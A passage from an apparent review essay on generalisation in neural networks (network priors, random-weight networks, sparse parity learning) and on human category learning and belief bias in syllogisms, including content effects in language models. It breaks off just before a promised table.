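Drawing weights at random would practically never have produced a network that fitted all 10,000 labels, so the experiment instead used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that describes infinitely wide networks with random weights and can be sampled directly.

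The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the functions from the Gaussian process misclassified 1.61%. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average probability over all possible functions is only about 10⁻³⁰. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement for other architectures, for film reviews and pictures of clothing, and for several variants of SGD.

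This agreement is less surprising than the huge number of possible functions makes it look. Some test images were much easier to misclassify than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a full set of 100 labels is roughly the product of the probabilities for the individual images. Two methods will favour the same few sets of labels as long as they misclassify each image with similar probability.

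The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The trained networks then misclassified 13.4% of the test images, compared with 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Training still found functions that made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process's results, but those functions made up only 24.3% of the trained networks' results. The other training runs ended at functions that the Gaussian process never produced.

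Mingard and colleagues suggest an explanation based on volume. The weight settings that compute a given function fill a region of weight space, and the network prior measures the size of that region. If one region is vastly larger than the others, gradient descent will probably end up in it from most starting points. Random labels make the regions more equal in size, so where training ends depends more on other features of its path.

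Training details also affected the results when the labels were correct. With one variant of SGD, the error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the step size reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With a different loss function, larger batches gave lower error instead. None of these changes affects the network prior, so the prior can't explain the differences in error.

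### Random draws from ordinary networks

Peleg and Hein (2024) object in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the 2020 comparison doesn't apply to the networks people use, because the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide networks. They drew the weights of ordinary networks at random and kept the networks that fitted the training data. This is practical only with very few examples. If each network assigned labels by coin flips, it would take 2¹⁶ = 65,536 draws on average to find one that fitted 16 examples, and each further example would double that. In one experiment, they collected 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 7, and trained another 2,000 by SGD on the same images.

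Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the two methods generalised about equally well. Peleg and Hein used the initial weights from that study and also found almost no difference on new images, where the trained networks were 83.6% accurate and the random ones 82.8%. But those initial weights were unusually large. Once a network with large weights classifies every training image correctly, its loss is already so low that gradient descent nearly stops. With standard initial weights, training kept improving the networks, and their accuracy rose to 96.3%. The random networks did not improve, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect how a ReLU network classifies images.

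Peleg and Hein then made the networks wider or deeper. Extra width improved the trained networks but made little difference to the random ones, so they attribute this benefit to SGD. The trained networks also kept the images farther from the boundary between the two classes. Extra depth reduced the accuracy of trained and random networks about equally, so they attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that this effect is always harmful.

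The difference in the amount of data probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2020 study. Many functions fit sixteen labels, so the method of choosing among them matters a lot. With 10,000 labels, both methods misclassified fewer than 2% of the test images, so they could disagree on only a small share of them. In the 2020 study, training also matched the Gaussian process more closely as the number of training images rose from 1,000 to 20,000.

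Mingard and colleagues distinguish why networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better, and they regard the prior as the main answer to the first question. Peleg and Hein's figures partly support this view. Random networks that fit 16 images had an error of 17%, compared with about 50% for guessing between two classes. But SGD also contributed substantially, reducing the error to under 4% and so removing nearly four fifths of the remaining errors.

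### Why one small solution accounts for many large ones

The random networks had no reason to prefer good solutions, yet they classified 83% of new images correctly. Buzaglo and colleagues explain how this can happen when a smaller network, which they call the teacher, would also solve the task. Suppose that a teacher with three hidden units computes the target on seven input bits, and that the large network has 100 hidden units. Each hidden unit has seven incoming weights and one outgoing weight, and each weight can take one of 16 values, including 0. The large network then has 800 weights, and it can copy the teacher as follows:

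1. Three of its hidden units take the teacher's 21 incoming weights and three outgoing weights.
2. The other 97 hidden units have outgoing weights of 0, so they don't affect the output.
3. The 679 incoming weights of those 97 units can then have any values at all.

A single small solution therefore corresponds to at least 16⁶⁷⁹ settings of the large network, all of which compute the same function. Only 121 of the 800 weights have to take particular values, so a random draw produces such a copy with probability 1/16¹²¹, or 2⁻⁴⁸⁴, compared with 2⁻³²⁰⁰ for any one complete setting of the weights.

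Some settings also produce networks that fit the training data but generalise badly. A network that is wrong on more than 10% of inputs fits n random examples with probability below 0.9ⁿ. On average, then, bad networks that fit the data make up less than 0.9ⁿ of all settings, and this upper bound halves with about every 6.6 extra examples. Copies of the teacher fit any number of examples, so their share never falls. After about 3,200 examples, the bound on the bad networks' share drops below the copies' share. With somewhat more data, a random network that fits the data will almost certainly be wrong on no more than 10% of inputs.

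This guarantee is useless for a function of seven bits, because the whole table has only 128 rows. The calculation does show that, as a network gets larger, the number of examples sufficient for good generalisation grows much more slowly than the number of weights. Each additional hidden unit adds eight weights, but a network that copies the teacher has to fix only one of them.

In a deeper network, each unit of the copy must also ignore the unused units in the layer before it. If the teacher is w units wide and the large network is W units wide, about wW of the W² weights in each layer have to take particular values. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the number is smaller if each unit has its own scaling factor, as in some common architectures, because setting that one factor to zero switches off an unused unit.

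### Continuous weights and wrong labels

This argument has a problem when weights vary continuously. A random weight is then never exactly 0, so the exact copies have no volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) solves this by also counting approximate copies. Around a suitable copy there is a small region in which every weight can vary slightly without changing any output by more than a chosen tolerance, and this region has volume.

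Errors can grow as they pass from one layer to the next, so a deep teacher may leave less room for variation. This adds a factor of d, the depth of the smaller network, to the bound. With high probability, the fraction of inputs on which a random network is wrong by more than the tolerance is at most about

wdWD / n,

where D is the depth of the large network and n is the number of examples. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and a dependence on the number of inputs and outputs. Doubling both the width and the depth of the large network gives it about eight times as many weights but raises the bound only fourfold. The bound holds for every smaller network that explains the data, so the best of them sets the limit, even if nobody knows what it is.

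Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong, although the random network must fit those too. Their proof adds a part to the smaller network that produces a narrow spike at each wrong label and has almost no effect elsewhere. The rule and its exceptions together then form a fairly small network that the large one can copy. With m wrong labels, the bound becomes

W(wD + m)d / n.

If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, their best resulting bound on the error is about Wε, where W is the network's width, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 100 units wide, the bound is uninformative unless well under 1% of the labels are wrong. It therefore can't explain why the Gaussian process, which corresponds to infinite width, still classified most test images correctly when 20% of the training labels were random.

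### What random networks leave unexplained

These proofs concern a learner that nobody could run on a realistic training set. Madhow and Wang wanted to find out how much generalisation is possible without help from the optimiser, so they chose a learner that favours none of the networks that fit. Their result helps explain how networks with far more weights than examples can generalise, but not why SGD scored 96.3% when random drawing scored 82.8%.

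It also doesn't explain the effects of width. The bounds of Buzaglo and colleagues and of Madhow and Wang get worse as the network gets wider, yet in Peleg and Hein's experiments extra width had little effect on random networks and improved trained ones. The bounds are only upper limits, so these results don't contradict them, but the bounds can't be used to predict which of two networks will generalise better.

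The theory also assumes that a small network can fit the data. A small network could not compute a random table, and neither drawing networks at random nor gradient descent would predict the table's unseen rows better than chance. Studying networks alone can't explain why so many real tasks have simple solutions.

Training also changes how an ordinary network's internal representations of different inputs relate to each other, whereas these relations stay fixed in the infinitely wide networks that the Gaussian process describes. These changes help a network reuse on one task what it learned on another. Mingard and colleagues expect this to be an important part of why trained networks do better than other methods on large datasets, and think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that training adds to the initial preference for simplicity.

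The network prior does not account for how long training takes. Given unlimited attempts, random draws from it will eventually produce any function the network can compute, but gradient descent has to reach that function step by step. If no direction that lowers the loss leads clearly towards the target, training can take very long even when only one function fits the data.

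## Parity: when the data fix the rule but training is slow to find it

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is easy to identify from data but hard to reach by gradient descent. Each input is a string of n random bits. The label depends on only k of them, called the hidden bits. It is 1 if an odd number of the hidden bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to work out which bits are the hidden ones.

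With three hidden bits among 50, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 possible sets, so identifying the right one takes log₂ 19,600 = 14.3 bits of information. A wrong set gives the correct label for a random input half the time. After 20 random examples, the expected number of wrong sets that still fit is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. In at least 98% of cases, then, only the correct set remains, and it determines every further label.

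An ideal observer with an unhelpful prior needs only slightly more data. If the correct set had a prior a thousand times lower than average, ten more examples would make up for it, because each example halves the expected weight of the wrong sets. The computation is also easy, because a wrong set fails after two examples on average, so a computer can test every set with about 39,000 checks.

### Why a nearly correct guess doesn't help

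Suppose the hidden bits are numbers 3, 17 and 41, and a learner guesses 3, 17 and 42. The guess gives the wrong label whenever bits 41 and 42 differ, which is half the time. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as for a guess with no correct bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner can't tell from the accuracy of its guesses which bits are right until it has all of them.

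Gradient descent relies on a similar kind of feedback. The part of the gradient that depends on the hidden set is a correlation between the label and some function of the input. But the 19,600 possible rules are uncorrelated with one another, so no function can correlate strongly with many of them. If the function's mean square is at most 1, its squared correlations with all the rules add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/19,600. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) proves the corresponding limit for each entry of the gradient.

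The informative part of a gradient entry is thus typically no larger than 1/140, the square root of that average. Averaging over a batch of B examples leaves noise of around 1/√B from chance differences between examples, so the noise falls to 1/140 only when the batch contains about 19,600 examples. With ten hidden bits instead of three, the batch would need about ten billion.

### The statistical query bound

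Computer scientists make this difficulty precise with the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. The learner in this model can query only averages, such as how often the first bit and the label are both 1, and never sees individual examples. Each answer may be off by up to a tolerance τ. Barak and colleagues show that learning parity with T queries requires T/τ² to be at least roughly nᵏ.

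The bound follows from the lack of correlation. For a query with tolerance τ, only about 1/τ² of the possible hidden sets, counted as a number and not a fraction, can shift the answer noticeably, so an uninformative answer rules out at most that many. With a tolerance of 0.1, that is 100 sets per query. Finding three hidden bits among 50 therefore takes around 200 queries, and finding ten takes around 100 million. A smaller tolerance reduces the number of queries but increases the number of examples needed to estimate each average, which is about 1/τ².

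*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether the bound applies to gradient descent depends on numerical precision and batch size. Suppose gradients are rounded to a precision ρ. If the batch size is much larger than log(n)/ρ², stochastic gradient descent can learn only what statistical queries can. If the batch size is below 1/(8ρ), it can imitate any method that learns from examples. When gradients are rounded to the nearest thousandth, the first result applies only to batches of well over a million examples, and the second only to batches of fewer than 125.

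This result uses networks that Abbe and colleagues designed for the purpose, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks can learn parity quickly. But it contradicts the claim in the online essay *The subset parity learning problem* that gradient descent can't solve the general problem in a feasible time with any architecture or batch size.

The bound also assumes the hidden set is unknown and the input bits are independent coin flips. A network whose initial weights already computed the right parity would need no training. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) finds that parity is easier to learn when the inputs have a helpful structure.

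### Gaussian elimination and noise

A method that combines individual examples can avoid the bound. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman describe the standard one in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. It treats each example as a linear equation modulo 2. Adding two examples gives another correct example, so if 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, then 101 has label 1. Once a learner has n examples, none of which is a sum of others, it can find the label of any input by adding some of them.

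Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden bits. For 50 bits, it needs about 50 examples and on the order of 50³ = 125,000 simple operations. It needs more examples than the ideal observer's 20 because it does not use the fact that only three bits are hidden. For the same reason, it takes no longer with 25 hidden bits, even though there are then 126 trillion possible sets.

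Wrong labels ruin this method. If each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2η)ˢ.

With an error rate of 10%, a sum of 25 labels is correct only 50.2% of the time. The same errors affect the ideal observer much less. Each label carries 0.53 bits of information instead of one, so identifying three hidden bits among 50 takes at least 27 examples instead of 15. An exhaustive search still works if it picks the set of bits that disagrees with the fewest labels, but it is slow when many bits are hidden.

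Blum and colleagues found a method slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ sets. It adds pairs of examples that match on a block of bits, so that the block cancels out, and repeats this with the next block. Each final sum then involves few labels. The running time and the number of examples are both 2 to a power proportional to n/log n. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) still lists this as the best known running time when the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to n. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) describes a later variant that needs far fewer examples but takes longer.

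Nobody has proved that there is no fast method for learning parity with noise, but cryptographers rely on the problem being hard. *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise* (Shiu, 2026) says that the security of HQC and Classic McEliece, two encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers, depends on this difficulty.

### Hidden progress during training

In 2022, Barak and colleagues tested how long ordinary training takes to learn parity without noise. They used inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four hidden bits, and networks ranging from a single sine-wave unit to a small transformer. Every training step used new random examples. For each combination of network, batch size, loss and type of initial weights, they tried four step sizes with 25 random starts each. In every combination, at least one step size led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth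 of its runs. The transformer needed batches of at least 16, as did two-layer networks with only k hidden units, the fewest that can represent the parity.

The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, close to the statistical query bound, though the growth became steeper for larger n. In most runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell suddenly. A network that changed its weights at random until it found the answer would produce a similar curve.

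Several results suggest that training does not find the rule by random search. Some random searches would succeed almost immediately, but none of a million training runs did. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and much less on the choice of training examples. Making a network wider also stopped helping beyond a certain size, whereas running more random searches in parallel would keep shortening the time to the first success.

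The gradient contains a small signal from the start. For one ReLU unit with 51 inputs, all its weights set to 1, and four hidden bits, the formula that Barak and colleagues use gives an average gradient with a size of about 0.0011 for each hidden bit and 0.00007 for each of the others. In a batch of 32 examples, the noise is about 0.12, about a hundred times the signal for a hidden bit. But the noise changes direction from batch to batch while the signal stays the same, so over many steps the weights on the hidden bits move furthest.

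This early movement barely affects accuracy, because the other bits still dominate the output. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network in which the weight on each hidden bit grows at a rate set by the product of the weights on the others. With three hidden bits and equal weights, each doubling of the weights takes half as long as the one before, so most of the visible improvement comes at the end. They also found that in ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight since the start of training rose steadily while the loss was still flat.

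Abrupt learning can also be hidden in the total loss when a network learns many tasks at once. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the loss on each parity task fell sharply, but at different times. The total loss fell 22.6 times as gradually as the loss on a typical single task.

### Transformers and functions of every bit

When all n bits count towards the parity, there is no hidden set to search for, but the function is still hard for transformers to learn. Their architecture can represent it, so Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, investigated whether the difficulty comes from how precisely the weights must be set.

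A function's sensitivity is the number of its n input bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is n for full parity, 1 for a function that returns the first bit, and grows only as √n for one that returns the majority value. Attention averages over many positions, so flipping one bit of a long input usually changes a transformer's internal numbers very little. To compute parity, the network has to amplify these differences, which it can do when it rescales its internal numbers, but this also amplifies the effect of any small change in the weights.

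Hahn and Rofin prove that for long enough inputs, a tiny random change to the weights of a transformer that computes parity will on average greatly alter its output. Gradient descent must therefore find a very small region of weight space. They found the same pattern when they trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. Networks that had learned parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those that had learned less sensitive functions were far more robust, and their robustness changed little with length.

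The theorem describes transformers that already compute parity, so it doesn't directly show how training proceeds. It also concerns very long inputs and implies little about any particular length. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) points out that multiplication and finding a median are similarly sensitive.

### Learning with intermediate steps

Full parity becomes much easier if the network writes down, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd, because each result depends only on the new bit and the previous result. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way were still robust to changes in their weights with inputs of around 300 bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve parity with these intermediate steps.

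Training on intermediate results also helps when the relevant bits are hidden, because it replaces one long search with several short ones. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes a tree in which each of the first results is the parity of two hidden bits, each later result combines two earlier ones, and the last result is the label. With four hidden bits among 50, the label could depend on any of 230,300 sets of bits, while each of the first results could depend on any of only 1,225 pairs.

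These intermediate labels give the network extra information about which bits are hidden, but an ideal observer would hardly need it, since the final labels of a few dozen examples are enough. In full parity, the running results add no information for an observer that knows the rule, because it can calculate them from the input. The intermediate labels must therefore help networks so much mainly by making the rule easier to find and compute.

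A network can sometimes compute parity without writing the steps down. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), small transformers trained to write steps scored 100% on parity at every length from 8 to 256, but fell to about 50% when the steps were erased. Other transformers wrote no steps but were trained on additional targets besides the final answer, and 15 of 18 runs succeeded. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gradually replaces the written steps with blanks during training, so that the network has to do the calculation internally.

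### A wrong preference or a failed search?

A network may give a wrong answer because it has learned a different rule that fits the data, or because it hasn't found any rule that fits. The second cause explains the errors in the main experiments of Barak and colleagues. While the loss was flat, the networks labelled each new batch almost at random, which they wouldn't have done if they had learned a different rule that fit the data.

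Training repeatedly on a fixed set of examples can produce both problems. Barak and colleagues found that some networks first memorised the labels and did badly on new inputs, then learned the parity much later, after more training on the same examples with a small penalty on large weights. This pattern is known as grokking. The memorised function fitted the data as well as the correct parity did, because the examples had ruled out every other parity but not every other function the networks could compute.

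The network prior also disfavors parity. Barak and colleagues note that the chance of a random network even roughly matching a given sparse parity shrinks exponentially with n. But relatively few examples can overcome a low prior. Buzaglo and colleagues' argument about copies of a small network implies that, with k fixed, a Bayesian with this prior would need a number of examples roughly proportional to n. The search must therefore be the reason training time grows as n to a power proportional to k.

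Parity is a clear case in which gradient descent doesn't behave like a sample from the Bayesian posterior, as *The subset parity learning problem* argues. The agreement between gradient descent and the posterior that Mingard and colleagues found on images doesn't carry over to parity. But the essay concedes that nobody has shown how often large language models' tasks contain problems like parity.

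### An ideal observer with limited computation

The usual ideal observer has unlimited computing time, which can make it an unreasonable standard. If cryptographers are right about parity with noise, no practical learner can predict the labels of a long enough problem better than chance, even when the examples fully identify the rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of information for observers with limited computation. Its examples include pseudorandom generators, programs whose output is determined by a short seed but looks random to any observer who lacks the seed and has only a feasible amount of computing time. Such an observer can do no better than assign each bit a probability of 50%. A network that stays at chance on a long, noisy parity problem may therefore be doing as well as any practical learner could.

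Limited computing time does not explain the networks' slow learning well when the data have no noise. Searching all 19,600 possible sets of three bits takes about as much computation as one training step for a network with 100 hidden units and a batch of 32 examples, so an observer with the network's computing budget would find the three hidden bits almost at once. The networks look close to ideal only when compared with an observer that has to learn from noisy averages.

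Which of these standards to use depends on what an experimenter wants to explain. An observer limited to noisy averages is fairer for judging how well gradient descent uses the feedback it gets, but it can't show whether another method would do better with the same examples and time. As with an assumed error rate, the experimenter has to set the observer's limits before seeing the network's scores.

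## People learning categories and judging arguments

People also learn with limited time and memory, and psychologists have tested them both on rules they must discover and on rules they already have. In the best-known experiment on discovering rules, published in 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins asked people to learn how eight objects were divided into two categories of four. The objects had three features with two values each, such as square or triangle, black or white, and large or small.

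There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many of them differ only in which feature has which role. Ignoring those differences leaves six types. In Type I, one feature decides the category. In Type II, two features decide it together, so black squares and white triangles might go in one category, and white squares and black triangles in the other. Types III, IV and V each have a one-feature rule that is right for six objects, with one exception in each category, and they differ in which objects are the exceptions. In Type VI, all three features matter equally. Type II is the parity of two hidden bits out of three, and Type VI is the parity of all three.

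On each trial, a person sees one object, chooses a category and learns the correct answer. The objects repeat in random order. An ideal observer with perfect memory would know every label after seeing each object once. Until then it would guess, and with no preference among the rules it would make about four mistakes on any type. Even with the worst possible prior, it would make at most eight, one for each object.

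The original study had only six participants. *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues, 1994) repeated it with 120 students, 40 for each type. Training stopped once a student had classified every object correctly in four consecutive passes, or after 400 trials. By trial 17, each student had seen every object twice.

| Type | Best simple description | Errors on trials 17–32 | Average number of errors in all |
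|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 2.5% | 4 |
| II | Two features combined | 15.6% | 13 |
| III | One feature with two exceptions | 28.6% | 24 |
| IV | One feature with two exceptions | 29.5% | 26 |
| V | One feature with two exceptions | 33.1% | 30 |
| VI | All three features combined | 34.1% | 57 |

The differences among Types III, IV and V were not significant, and the order matches the one Shepard and colleagues found. On Type I, the students made about as many mistakes as an ideal observer with no preference among the rules. On Type VI, they made 57 mistakes. If they remembered and trusted every label, a prior could account for at most eight of them.

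Forgetting must explain many of the errors but not the order of difficulty, since all six types should be about equally hard if people memorised the objects one by one. Generalising from similar objects doesn't explain the order either. In Type II, each object shares its category with only one of the three objects that differ from it in a single feature. In Types III and IV the average is 1.5, so a learner that relies on similarity should find Type II harder. Shepard and colleagues suggested that people learn to ignore the irrelevant feature in Type II, which leaves them only four combinations to learn.

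### When Type II is no easier

Later work suggests that the advantage of Type II depends on the instructions, the features and the learners. *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning* (Pape, Kurtz and Sayama, 2014) describes a review and series of experiments by Kurtz and others in which Type II was easier than Types III to V only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Adults find Type II harder than Types III to V when the features are difficult to tell apart, as with the brightness and saturation of a colour. Type II was also harder than Types III to V for four rhesus monkeys, and harder than Types III and IV for children aged three, five and eight.

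*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* reports a replication with 228 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They learned Type I as quickly as the students had, but their error rates on Type II were close to those on Types III to V. On most types they took nearly twice as long as the students, and many never mastered the rule. The researchers varied pay on two of the types, and higher pay did not significantly change the error rates on either.

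Some of these participants wrote afterwards that they thought the rule had changed between blocks of trials. For anyone who believed this, labels from earlier blocks no longer determined the answers, so some of these errors may have been reasonable.

People's performance also depends on which feature is irrelevant. *REFRESH*, a study of how people perceive similarity, reports that one set of experiments found an advantage for Type II only when size was irrelevant, while another found it only when shape was irrelevant. The more alike the two shapes looked, the better people did when shape was irrelevant. An ideal observer that can tell the shapes apart would do equally well in every version.

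### Short descriptions are easier to learn

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category is harder to learn the longer its shortest description is. He measured length by counting the feature values in the shortest logical formula he could find for the category. "Square" has a length of 1, and "black and square, or white and triangular" has a length of 4. For the six types, his lengths were 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty in the table.

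Feldman then tested 41 kinds of category with three or four features. For 10 to 20 seconds, people saw all the objects at once, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species of amoeba. They then had to classify every object from memory. Although they had been shown every answer, their accuracy fell as the formulas describing the categories got longer.

People also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the examples. An ideal observer would do equally well either way, because a list of the non-examples carries the same information. Formula length and the choice of labels together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

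Compression is a natural explanation for this result. A person who notices that all the examples are square has one fact to remember instead of eight or sixteen. On this account, simplicity matters because memory is limited, even if people doubt none of the labels.

### Treating labels as exceptions

*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) offers a different explanation, in which people do doubt the labels. In its Rational Rules model, a learner considers every rule that consists of one or more alternatives, each a list of required feature values. A random process builds these rules piece by piece, and a rule's prior is the probability that the process produces it. Every extra piece lowers that probability, so short rules have much higher priors than long ones.

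The model also allows any label to be an outlier, an exception that the rule need not explain. The posterior is

P(rule | labels) ∝ P(rule) × e^(−bQ),

where Q is the number of examples the rule gets wrong and b sets how costly each one is. Each mistake only divides a rule's probability by eᵇ, so a simple rule can survive.

Goodman and colleagues illustrate this with nine labelled objects that have four features each. The rule "the first feature is 0" labels seven of them correctly, while a rule that labels all nine correctly must include four feature values. The simple rule's prior is tens of thousands of times as high as the exact rule's. With b = 1, the simple rule's two mistakes divide its probability by only about 7, so it remains far more probable than the exact rule. With b = 6, they divide it by about 160,000, which makes the exact rule more probable.

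People trained on these nine objects behaved much like the model with b = 1. They put one object that the experimenter had labelled A in category A only 61% of the time, the same rate as the model. Across the nine objects and seven new ones, the model accounted for 98% of the variance in people's average answers. Such averages don't show that any one person was uncertain. Goodman and colleagues think it more likely that each person adopts one or a few rules, and that different people choose different rules.

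With b = 3, the model's predicted error rates on Types I to VI are 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, in the same order as people's. Formula length alone would not give this order. Feldman's method, which is not guaranteed to find the shortest formula, gave Type III a length of 6. Goodman and colleagues point out that Type III can also be written with four feature values, for example as "small squares and large black objects". By that count, Types II and III should be equally hard.

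The Rational Rules model separates Types II and III because a one-feature rule can make fewer mistakes on Type III. Under the model's prior, a one-feature rule is around 20,000 times as probable as the exact rule for both types. On Type III, the best one-feature rule makes two mistakes, which with b = 3 divide its probability by about 400, so it remains more probable than the exact rule. On Type II, every one-feature rule makes four mistakes, which divide its probability by about 160,000, so the exact rule becomes more probable. The predicted error rates of 24% and 25% on Types III to V are almost exactly what a learner would get by following a rule that misclassifies two of the eight objects.

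In the model, seeing every example N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N, because repetition makes it less likely that a label is an outlier. The exact rule overtakes the one-feature rules when b reaches about 2.5 on Type II and about 5 on Type III, so Type III needs about twice as many repetitions. At b = 1, the one-feature rules still lead on both types, and Type II is harder because its one-feature rules are right only half the time. This resembles the order found with monkeys and with features that are hard to separate, though Goodman and colleagues say the match could be accidental.

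The treatment of repetition is questionable. If an object is an exception to the rule, it will have the same label every time, so repeating the label gives no reason to look for a different rule. Repetition is informative only if each label has an independent chance of being wrong. Repetition could also improve people's answers by giving them more chances to memorise the objects, without changing how much they trust the labels.

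Goodman and colleagues also chose b from eight values to fit people's answers, and critics of Bayesian models object to this kind of freedom. But a single value of b has to account for the answers on all sixteen objects, and the observed ranking of the six types holds for a fairly wide range of values. The model is therefore more constrained than one with an error rate chosen separately for each mistake. It is still an ideal observer, but for a world where labels are unreliable. Everyday categories have exceptions, so people may expect them in a laboratory task that has none.

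### Training the Rational Rules prior into a network

If a simplicity prior explains how people learn categories, a network with the same prior should learn them in a similar way. Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, tried to produce one by the method that McCoy and Griffiths had used for artificial languages. They drew 10,000 rules from the Rational Rules prior and used each to label up to 20 examples, with a chance of error set by b (27% for b = 1 and 0.1% for b = 7). Training then repeated these steps:

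1. Starting from a shared set of weights, the network takes some steps of gradient descent on one rule's examples.
2. The computer measures how well the adjusted network classifies all 16 possible objects.
3. It changes the shared starting weights so that the same few steps would have led to a better result.

The network's starting weights encode the prior. On the nine objects described above, the network's answers accounted for 95% of the variance in people's answers. A network with the same architecture but random starting weights gave every object a 52% probability of being in category A, so it had learned nothing useful from so few examples. The trained network also reproduced the order of difficulty of the six types, including the reversal of Types II and III when b was low.

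The network matched people's judgments poorly in a different experiment, in which eight of the 16 objects had labels. The first two features each predicted six of the labels. A rule that put an object in category A if its third and fourth features matched predicted all eight. By the end of training, people mostly applied the matching rule to the eight unlabelled objects. The network, trained with b = 7, classified all eight labelled objects correctly but favoured the opposite category from people on every unlabelled one. For the object whose features were all 0, people chose category A 66% of the time, while the Rational Rules model gave that category a probability of 56% and the network gave it 14%.

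Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the matching rule was too rare in the network's training. The rule has to include four feature values, so its prior is low, and the training rules were sampled from that prior. Under the grammar, rules that depend on whether two features match come up roughly once in 10,000 draws, so the 10,000 training rules probably included at most one or two. The fit was better with b = 1, probably because a higher error rate makes simpler rules acceptable, and the network had been trained on many of those.

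This failure concerns the prior, because the labels did not determine the answers for the eight remaining objects. It would not have shown up on the six types, where people and networks classify only objects whose labels they have already seen. The explanation is plausible, but Marinescu and colleagues did not test it by training on more of the rare rules. That would be difficult without changing the prior they wanted the network to learn, although a larger sample from the same prior would contain more of these rules.

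A network trained to imitate a Bayesian model can also be trained further on people's answers, and can then fit people better than the Bayesian model does. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026) did this with transformers in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*. On the six types, the transformer that had only imitated the Bayesian model predicted new human answers almost as well as the model itself. After further training, its predictions were clearly better than the Bayesian model's. A transformer trained only on people's answers did worst.

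The improvement shows that people's answers have regularities that the Bayesian model misses, but not whether the model's prior is the cause. In another of Lake and colleagues' tasks, people see a few numbers from an unknown set and judge which others belong to it. When the researchers refitted only the Bayesian model's prior to people's answers, its predictions for new questions hardly changed. Refitting the likelihood as well produced most of the adjusted transformer's gain. At least on that task, people seem to differ from the model mainly in how they relate examples to hypotheses.

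### Judging whether a conclusion follows

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever both premises are. Here the rule is given, and the form of the argument alone determines the answer:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Penguins are birds. So penguins have feathers. | All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly. |
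| Invalid | All roses are plants. Some plants have thorns. So some roses have thorns. | All roses are plants. Some plants are trees. So some roses are trees. |

The two arguments in each row have the same form, so an ideal observer would judge them alike. Evans, Barston and Pollard compared these four kinds of argument in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). People accepted believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones, and the difference was greater for invalid arguments. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias.

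Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024). *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested later models and found that most still did better when logic and plausibility agreed. But the models judged validity much better than plausibility, which the study describes as the opposite of the human tendency. A model can therefore judge validity well overall and still be biased by content.

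This bias differs from the output probability effect in ciphers, where the improbable text is the answer itself. When a model judges a syllogism, the possible answers are "valid" and "invalid" whatever the argument is about, so the general frequency of those two words can't explain why the model treats an argument concluding that penguins have feathers differently from one concluding that penguins fly. The plausibility of the conclusion has to affect how the model assesses the argument.

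### Response bias or reasonable doubt?

One explanation is response bias, in which belief affects how willing people are to say "valid" but not how well they analyse the argument. Suppose people work out the correct answer 60% of the time and otherwise guess, saying "valid" to 80% of believable conclusions and 20% of unbelievable ones. Or suppose they always have some impression of an argument's strength and accept the argument if that impression passes a threshold, which is lower for believable conclusions. The table gives the percentage of arguments they would accept in each case, using illustrative numbers.

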